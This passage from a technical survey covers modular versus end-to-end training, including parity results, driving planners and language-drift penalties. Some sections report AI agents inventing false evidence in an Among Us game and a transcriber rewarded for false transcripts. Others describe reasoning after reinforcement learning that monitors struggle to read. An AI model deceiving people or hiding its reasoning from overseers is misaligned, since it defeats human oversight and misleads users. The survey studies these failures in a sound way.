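With these labels, a simple recurrent network provably reaches any chosen error rate in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d. Without them, gradient descent stays near chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially. The positive result requires a wide enough network, a correct label for every step, and steps that each depend on only a few earlier values. The negative result covers only full gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity from a specially constructed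 starting point.

Wies and colleagues extend the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from the final answers alone. They also trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a common language model, on parity. With 32-bit inputs, it had learned nothing after two million steps without intermediate labels, but it learned the task easily with them.

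For parity, the examples contain enough information, and the obstacle is computation. If the answers contain no errors, solving linear equations recovers the relevant positions from slightly more than d examples. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, ask how much intermediate labels reduce the number of examples needed when computation is unlimited. They study an unknown rule that a model applies T times, adding one symbol each time. If the training data show every symbol, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. If they show only the last symbol, that number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between. These results assume error-free data and a true rule that belongs to a family of limited complexity.

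*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on the saving. For M steps and a target error of ε, training on final answers needs at most

(40M/ε) · (1 + m)

examples, where m is the number needed with every step shown and a target error of ε/24. Final answers are therefore never exponentially less informative in this setting. But the learner in the proof tries every possible combination of the missing labels, which is impractical except for tiny problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that even for repeated linear classifiers, learning from final answers can be computationally hard when learning from the steps is easy.

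Learning to predict intermediate labels can also take more examples than learning the final task. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that all give the same output after two steps. The final task therefore needs no training examples, but the family can be chosen so that learning a single step needs arbitrarily many.

All of these results are about adding labels. Wies and colleagues train one network on the intermediate and final labels together, so their proof doesn't show that a developer should also block gradients between the steps.

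### Modules that learn alone but not together

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found that joint training can fail even when each module is easy to train. Each of his modules had to copy one of ten symbols through a layer of only four neurons. Each module added to the chain raised training time about tenfold. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not learned the task after a billion gradient computations.

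He then attached these copying modules to a network that recognises handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. One extra module lowered accuracy slightly. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, training failed completely. Starting from a well-trained first layer didn't help.

These chains are unusually hard for gradient descent. Each module applies a logistic function, whose slope is at most a quarter, so gradients shrink as they pass back through the chain. The chains also lack the shortcut connections that most deep networks now use to avoid this problem. Glasmachers describes his examples as somewhat contrived.

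Glasmachers's planning experiment failed for a reason more likely to apply to current systems. A simulated robot had to choose five moves in advance on a small map. One module predicted the result of each move, and another used those predictions to choose moves. Training both at once worked in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. The predictor learned only from the moves the chooser made, and the chooser learned only from the predictor, so bad early choices kept both from improving. When Glasmachers trained the predictor on random moves first and the chooser afterwards, each learned without trouble.

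### Fitting a module for accuracy or for the decision

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares separate and integrated training when the downstream step is a fixed calculation. Suppose a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand. A model estimates how demand varies, and a formula turns that estimate into the cheapest order. Separate training picks the model parameters that best fit past demand, while integrated training picks those whose orders would have cost least.

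Regret here is the extra expected cost compared with the best possible order. If the model family contains the true distribution, separate training has lower regret in large samples, and its regret is no more likely than that of integrated training to exceed any given level. If the family doesn't contain it, integrated training approaches a regret that is no higher than that of separate training, and usually lower, as the sample grows.

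Near the true parameters θ₀, the regret of an estimate θ is approximately

½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀),

where the matrix H measures how quickly the cost rises as the parameters move away from θ₀. Both methods approach θ₀ when the family is correct, so the better method is the one whose estimates vary less. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution, has the lowest possible variance in large samples.

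For instance, suppose a shop loses as much on an unsold unit as on a missed sale, so its best order is the median demand. The shop assumes that demand follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. With separate training it orders the average of past demand, and with integrated training it orders the median. If demand does follow a bell curve, the average is the more precise estimate, and integrated training has about 57% more regret.

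If demand instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, which has a long tail of busy days, the best order is 69. With separate training, the shop orders about 100 however much data it collects. Its expected cost stays about 6% above the minimum, while the cost under integrated training approaches the minimum as data accumulates.

The theorems assume independent examples, smooth expected costs and a unique best solution. The result for correct model families also requires that the model have no more parameters than there are decisions to make, which rules out most neural networks. It further assumes that the downstream calculation is right whenever its input is right, which is not true in the two-module example with b fixed at 2.5.

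No real model family is exactly correct, so researchers have since studied how wrong one can be before integrated training does better. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that separate training can still be better when the family is nearly right. According to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025), separate training is better when the model's error is much smaller than the noise in the data, and integrated training is better when the error is much larger. When the two are similar, either method can be better.

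Which training method is better therefore depends on the amount of data, because more data reduces the noise but not the model's error. If mean and median demand differ by a tenth of the standard deviation, separate training has lower regret up to roughly 57 observations, and integrated training has lower regret after that.

### UniAD and the value of connected tasks

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD, which applied intermediate supervision to a whole driving system. Its modules track other road users, map the road, forecast movements, predict which areas will be occupied and plan the car's path. They pass each other learned vectors called queries (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024), and each module has its own labels and loss.

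Hu and colleagues first trained the tracking and mapping modules for six passes through the data, then trained everything together for 20 passes. In this second stage, the planning loss could change the perception modules, while the perception losses kept the readable outputs close to their labels. Their ablation compared the planned paths with those of human drivers.

| Version | Average distance from human path | Average collision rate |
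|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks as parallel heads on a shared network | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| UniAD, with the tasks connected | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Hu and colleagues found that adding labels for other tasks made planning slightly worse when the planner didn't use those tasks' outputs. Planning improved only when they connected the modules. However, the planning-only version lacked both the extra modules and their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision.

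The test was also open-loop, meaning that the system planned from recorded drives and its decisions didn't affect what happened next. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a closed-loop test, where the simulated car follows its own plan. UniAD had a driving score of 45.12. A new objective that scored candidate speeds lowered this to 40.50 with UniAD's planning module but raised it to 59.44 with a new planning module. The paper attributes this to UniAD's planner compressing all its scene information into a single query. If so, better upstream labels would do little for the planner until it could use more of that information.

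### Planners with and without perception labels

Some newer planners, including *GGDriver* (2026), need no perception labels. An earlier example is UAD, from *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024). Without manual 3D labels, UAD had a collision rate of 0.43% at a three-second planning horizon, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and ran 3.4 times as fast. Because UAD's architecture also differs from UniAD's, this result shows that a planner can do well without such labels, but not that removing them helps.

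Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They trained the planner TransFuser with and without labels for nearby vehicles and a top-down map of the scene. They also tested an extra loss that pulled the planner's visual features towards those of a large, frozen vision model, using five such models in turn. The scores combine safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

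| TransFuser | With perception labels | Without perception labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Best of five vision models | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Worst of five vision models | 88.8 | 86.4 |

The labels add one point with ordinary features, almost nothing with the best vision model and 2.4 points with the worst. This suggests that they mostly give the planner information about the scene that a good pretrained model already supplies. Another planner, DiffusionDrive, had a best score of 92.3 without labels and 91.9 with them. Differences this small could come from variation between training runs.

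These labels train extra outputs alongside the planner, which works from the shared features. Removing the labels therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but engineers lose a readable map they could inspect. Even with the labels, the planner may not rely on that map.

Other studies keep the labels and vary how closely perception and planning work together. In *UniTeD* (2026), a unified design scored 2.8 points higher than one with separate perception and planning. *HiP-AD* (2025) found that running perception and planning side by side, with repeated exchanges between them, worked much better than finishing perception first. Both comparisons change how information moves forward as well as how the modules train, so they don't show how much a stop-gradient alone would reduce accuracy.

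These scores cannot be compared across tests. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises comparing only planners tested under the same protocol, because matching recorded human driving is a different task from driving in traffic that reacts to the car.

### What driving companies say

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driverless taxi system end to end, with gradients passing through the whole model. The components exchange learned vectors that carry rich information, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in readable form. Waymo uses these outputs to check planned paths while the car drives, to run simulations and to score driving during training.

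In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar", according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. It names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that have gone further towards end-to-end networks.

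Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, argues the opposite in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He recalls that Tesla's explicit modular design was much easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.

Competitors made these statements about their own designs, and none gave a measured performance gap. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure reflects its sensors, maps, choice of routes and testing as well as its interfaces. Both sides recognize the trade-off, since Elluswamy concedes that modules are easier to debug and Waymo passes learned vectors alongside its readable outputs.

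The question of independence raised by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof also applies to Waymo's design. Waymo describes the onboard check as separate from the model that generates the path. But if both rely on objects found by the same perception network, both could miss an object that the network misses, so the check would catch planning errors more reliably than perception errors.

### Replacing one module for a new eye scanner

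A readable interface can also make a system easier to adapt. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans with two networks. The first turns the scan into a map of tissue types, which a doctor can inspect. The second reads only this map and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The first network learned from 877 hand-labelled scans, and the second from 14,884 tissue maps with known diagnoses.

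The system's referral recommendations were wrong 5.5% of the time on scans from the type of scanner used for training, and 46.6% of the time on scans from a different type. De Fauw and colleagues retrained the first network with 152 hand-labelled scans from the new type and left the second network unchanged. The error rate on those scans fell to 3.4%, or four of 116 patients.

The second network needed no retraining because the map meant the same thing whichever scanner produced the image. A network without this interface would probably have needed many new scans with confirmed diagnoses. The test set for the new scanner was too small to show that the system worked better there than on the original scanner. These error rates show how much the interface helped when the scanner changed. A performance gap measured on one scanner would not include that benefit.

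### When the gap is positive, zero or negative

Interface-preserving training is likely to beat end-to-end training when the intermediate steps are right for the task and hard to discover from the final answer. Parity is the extreme case, and Glasmachers' robot is a milder one. Interface-preserving training can also do better when final labels are scarce and the module's specification is nearly correct, because fitting the specification then gives a more precise estimate than fitting the final decision.

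The gap should be near zero when the modules would learn the necessary information anyway and the downstream module can adapt to the agreed signal. TransFuser with the best vision model is close to this case.

Intermediate supervision is likely to lower final-task accuracy when the agreed signal omits information the task needs, as hard concepts did on PartImageNet, or when a fixed downstream module works better with an incorrect signal. Adding intermediate labels while keeping the final loss usually reduces accuracy less than blocking that loss, but joint training may recover the lost accuracy through leakage.

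Developers can get some idea of what causes the gap by measuring it at several training set sizes. An advantage from faster learning should shrink with more data, whereas a loss caused by an incomplete interface should remain. In the shop example, separate training is ahead after 20 observations and behind after 200, so a small pilot study would have favoured the wrong method for a system trained on much more data.

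## Penalties that hold an interface to its agreed meaning

Intermediate supervision needs correct values for the interface, and a stop-gradient discards everything the final loss could teach the upstream module. An interface regularizer avoids both problems by adding a penalty to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ · P(s, r).

Here s is the interface signal, r is a reference that stands for its agreed form or meaning, P measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the two-module example, P was (a − 2)², which compared a with its correct value. Developers of real systems often don't have the correct value, so they penalise something they can measure, such as how improbable a text is or how much extra information a signal carries. (AEGIS also measures a distance from a reference, but uses it to correct the task gradient instead of adding it to the loss.)

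### Language drift between two translators

Language drift is interface drift that occurs when modules communicate in human language. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured it in a chain of two translators. Module A translated French into English, and module B translated that English into German. They first trained each module on transcribed talks, then trained the two together on photograph captions, using only the French and German versions. They held back the English captions to measure how far A's English had drifted.

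A learned by reinforcement. Its reward for a message m was

R = log p_B(German | m) + β₁ log p_LM(m) + β₂ log p_I(image | m).

The first term is high when B assigns high probability to the correct German sentence. The second favours text to which a separate language model assigns high probability, so it penalises unnatural English. The third favours messages from which another model can identify the captioned photograph. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation.

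| Training | English messages | German output |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on captions | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| A frozen, B trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Joint, no penalty | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Joint, image term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Joint, fluency term | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Joint, both terms | 24.8 | 28.1 |

Joint training without a penalty raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. One pair of modules used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the English reference contained "child". No training text linked the two words, but module B could translate "punk" as the German word for child.

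With both terms, the performance gap was +3.6 points, so the penalties improved performance on the final task as well as the English. This may be because B had learned to read real English, and the penalties kept A from searching among messages far outside that language. Freezing A preserved the English completely but gave a gap of −2.1 points.

Training with the fluency term alone produced messages that a language model rated as slightly more fluent than those from training with both terms, but they were further from the correct English. They also contained too many quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions.

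### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, compared two other ways to protect the English in the same translation game. One adds a loss on human translations,

L = L_task + α · L_human,

so that A keeps practising real English during joint training. The other, seeded iterated learning, has no penalty term. It repeats four steps:

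1. Copy the current modules, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the final task for a short time.
3. Let the teacher version of A translate some sentences, and train the student version to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student version of A and train the student version of B to work with it.

The limit on imitation serves the same purpose as λ. A student that imitates only briefly tends to learn the regular patterns in the teacher's language and miss its newly invented quirks.

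Without protection, joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. The loss on human translations stopped the drift when α was 1 or 5, and the German score rose by 11.7 and 9.0 points, respectively. When α was 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points, but the English still deteriorated. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level.

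The protection lasts only while the procedure continues. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score soon fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

A penalty can also fail while it is still being applied. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that the loss on human translations held the English steady for about 150,000 steps, after which the English score suddenly collapsed. A larger α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. As the English score collapsed, the gradients of the task loss and the human-translation loss, which had been roughly unrelated, began to point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect that the talks used for L_human differed too much from the captions. In their runs, adding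 the same loss to the teachers' training in seeded iterated learning prevented the collapse.

### Language models trained together

With large language models, developers usually take the model before reinforcement learning as the reference. If π(w) is the probability that the trained model gives to a message w and π₀(w) is the reference model's probability, the penalty is

λ · log( π(w) / π₀(w) ).

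Its average over the trained model's messages is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this penalty in a version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote out an imposter who is killing them. Each player is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the crewmates discuss what they have seen before they vote. When λ was too low, every model trained by reinforcement learning began writing random tokens within a few rounds of training and stopped improving at the game.

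Sometimes the crewmates learned to output blank lines in the discussion and vote out whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that had learned the convention or with a crewmate that hadn't. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate so that it could not learn the convention.

The final method doubled the win rate of ordinary reinforcement learning, and its messages stayed in English. But the crewmates sometimes invented evidence. Part of the reward for a message was

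B_after − B_before,

where B adds up the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. A false report that convinces the others earns as much as a true one. A sentence such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" can therefore come to mean "vote for Green" instead of describing something the speaker saw. The language penalty doesn't prevent this, because the invented report is ordinary English.

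Some developers have agents exchange hidden vectors instead of text, so a penalty on unnatural English cannot be applied to their messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes one such system, LatentMAS, which gained 14.6% without any training.

### Does limiting drift always cost reward?

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that a limit on language drift also limits the reward a reasoning model can reach. It defines drift as the average KL divergence between what people would write and what the model writes, counting the reasoning and the answer together.

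Because the definition includes the answer, the theorem implies less about readable reasoning than it may seem to. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time and a model does so 99.9% of the time. Even if the model's reasoning reads exactly as a person's would, the difference in answers alone gives a drift of 0.88, and each further tenfold cut in the model's error rate adds about 0.46.

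Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model with human-like reasoning would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, so the meaning of the reasoning would have changed. That is a reasonable concern for problems beyond human ability, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much a given limit would reduce reward, and they did not test it experimentally. They cite one practical case, in which DeepSeek's developers penalised a model for mixing languages in its reasoning. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell.

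### Limiting what a concept can carry

A language penalty limits the form of a signal. Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, the method in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, limit its content. An ordinary concept bottleneck model requires the number z_j to reveal concept c_j but doesn't forbid it from revealing anything else. The new penalty is

γ · Σ_j KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ),

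where p is the distribution of z_j given the whole input x, and q is its distribution given only the true concept. The penalty is zero when the rest of the input makes no difference to z_j. Averaged over the data, it gives an upper bound on the extra information that z_j carries, which is why the method is called variational.

For yes-or-no concepts, the calculation is simple. The concept module outputs a number f_j(x), and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the penalty for each concept becomes

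(γ/2) · ( f_j(x) − target )².

In the earlier example, a leaky model output slightly different values for two species with red wings. This penalty pulls both values towards 3. If they still differed by 0.1, the noise would hide most of the difference, and the best possible guess of the species from one noisy value would be right only 52% of the time.

To measure leakage, the experiments left some known attributes off the concept list. The leakage score is the share of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the signal removes beyond what the true concepts remove.

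| Dataset | Leakage: none, light, heavy penalty | Task accuracy: none, light, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1%, 2.5%, 0.0% | 100%, 100%, 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5%, 18.0%, 17.6% | 73.8%, 72.4%, 70.5% |
| CUB birds | 3.8%, 3.4%, 2.4% | 77.6%, 78.3%, 73.5% |

A heavy penalty lowered concept accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, it lowered task accuracy by 3.3 points and removed little of the leakage. On birds, the fall in leakage is not much larger than the variation between runs.

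The Shapes3D task is to name an object's shape, but the listed concepts contain almost no information about shape, so accuracy drops to 30.1% under the heavy penalty. Under the light penalty, accuracy was still 100% even though measured leakage was only 2.5%, so the signal must still have carried the shape. The leakage score did not detect this because it tracked the colours of the floor and walls. A light penalty seems to remove information that doesn't help the task and leave the information that does.

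Light and medium penalties nevertheless gave the best response to interventions on CIFAR-10 and birds when people corrected only some of the concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model could get worse as people corrected more concepts.

### Staying compatible with older modules

The reference can also be an earlier version of the system. To keep a search system's stored vectors usable when its model is replaced, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, train the new model φ_new with the loss

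L(φ_new, w_new) + λ · L(φ_new, w_old),

where w_new is a new classifier and w_old is the old model's classifier, held fixed. The second term is large when the old classifier can't read the new vectors. The aim is that searching old stored vectors with new query vectors should work better than using the old model for both. Shen and colleagues achieved this in face recognition without sacrificing accuracy.

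This penalty preserves the old signal's meaning even if that meaning was wrong. If the old version of the two-module system had drifted to a = b = 2.449, requiring a new module A to work with the old B would hold a at 2.449 instead of the correct 2.

*LegoNN* (Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues, 2022) builds compatibility into the interface's format by having an encoder pass a decoder a sequence of probability distributions over a fixed vocabulary instead of hidden vectors. A decoder trained to translate German into English also worked without retraining in systems for Romanian translation and English speech recognition, which matched or beat their baselines. A shared vocabulary makes modules easier to exchange, but the exact probabilities can still leak information, as they do in a soft concept bottleneck.

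### Encouraging separate clusters

Other penalties act on the connections inside a network, to make parts of it more separate. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons of neighbouring layers into clusters and define clusterability as

C = (sum of w² over connections within clusters) / (sum of w² over all connections),

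where w is the strength of a connection. They then minimise L_task − λC. The best split they found of an ordinary image classifier into two clusters scored about 0.6, when a random split would score 0.5.

After training with the penalty, Golechha and colleagues switched clusters on and off in a CIFAR-10 classifier. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. Without the penalty, the set of connections needed to recognise each class was 61% larger on average. They saw no loss of performance on the tasks they tried, but show that separate clusters limit the range of functions a network can compute, so performance might drop on a harder task.

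Their test on GPT-2 small, a language model, is harder to interpret. They took predictions that the full model got right and reran them with only one of its four clusters switched on at a time. About 30% of these predictions needed more than one cluster in an ordinary fine-tuned model, compared with about 1% after modular training. If one cluster is enough for nearly every prediction, some clusters may be duplicating one another's work instead of specialising.

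Brain-inspired modular training, from Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, doesn't need clusters chosen in advance. It places every neuron at a point in space and adds a wiring cost,

λ · Σ d · |w|,

where d is the length of a connection. During training it also swaps neurons within a layer whenever that shortens the wiring. When two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two visibly separate parts. Another network had to compute the distance between two points, and one of its neurons came to carry the squared distance, a natural intermediate step.

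Liu and colleagues report little or no loss of performance on these small tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy on an arithmetic task stayed at 100%. The error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, but remained small. In the arithmetic task, the network formed three modules that looked separate, and removing any one of them cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%. Their outputs combined like votes on the same answer, so the visible separation didn't give the modules different roles.

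### Changes in meaning that a penalty misses

All these penalties measure a proxy for the agreed meaning, so training can satisfy them while the meaning changes. A fluency penalty can even encourage drift. Suppose a language model assigns "set a timer for ten minutes" 20 times the probability of "give me a shout in ten minutes". If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the voice assistant's transcriber gets an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30 for writing the first sentence when the user said the second. The false transcript also leads to the right timer more often, so it scores higher on both parts of the reward.

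Penalties on structure leave the same gap as AEGIS, because two neurons in a cluster can swap places without changing its clusterability, even though another module would then misread them.

Developers can detect such changes by measuring form and meaning separately. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues used one model to score the fluency of the English and another to check its meaning by picking the captioned photograph out of 20. Seeded iterated learning improved fluency by 11% but left the meaning score unchanged, so the messages had become more natural without describing the pictures any better. Lee and colleagues had used a similar image model in the reward, so it could no longer serve as an independent check.

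An average score can hide a change in the meaning of one word. To find cases like "punk", developers can collect the inputs that lead a module to use each common word and compare those inputs with the word's normal meaning.

A reader that did not train with the sender can reveal a private code. Sullivan and Koller tested three small models on school mathematics by showing three other language models increasingly long portions of each model's reasoning, without the question, and asking them to guess its answer. For two of the tested models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions. Models from separate runs of the same reinforcement learning also had trouble reading one another's reasoning, so a monitor trained in the same way may not understand it. The third tested model mainly had to learn to stop after answering, and its reasoning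 stayed about as readable.

An outside reader would not catch the false transcript, because anyone who reads "set a timer for ten minutes" will choose the right command. Only a comparison with the recording shows that the user said something else. Similarly, the invented sightings in *Among Us* have to be checked against the game's log. Buck and colleagues' question-rewriting agent would fail both the outside reader's test and a comparison with the source, since its questions were hard for people to read and no longer matched the originals.

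Neither test rules out leakage, so developers also need to check for it, for example by using the score that Makonnen and colleagues propose or by intervening on the signal. They need to repeat these checks until training ends. In the translation game, a test at 100,000 steps would have found the English intact, but it collapsed about 50,000 steps later.
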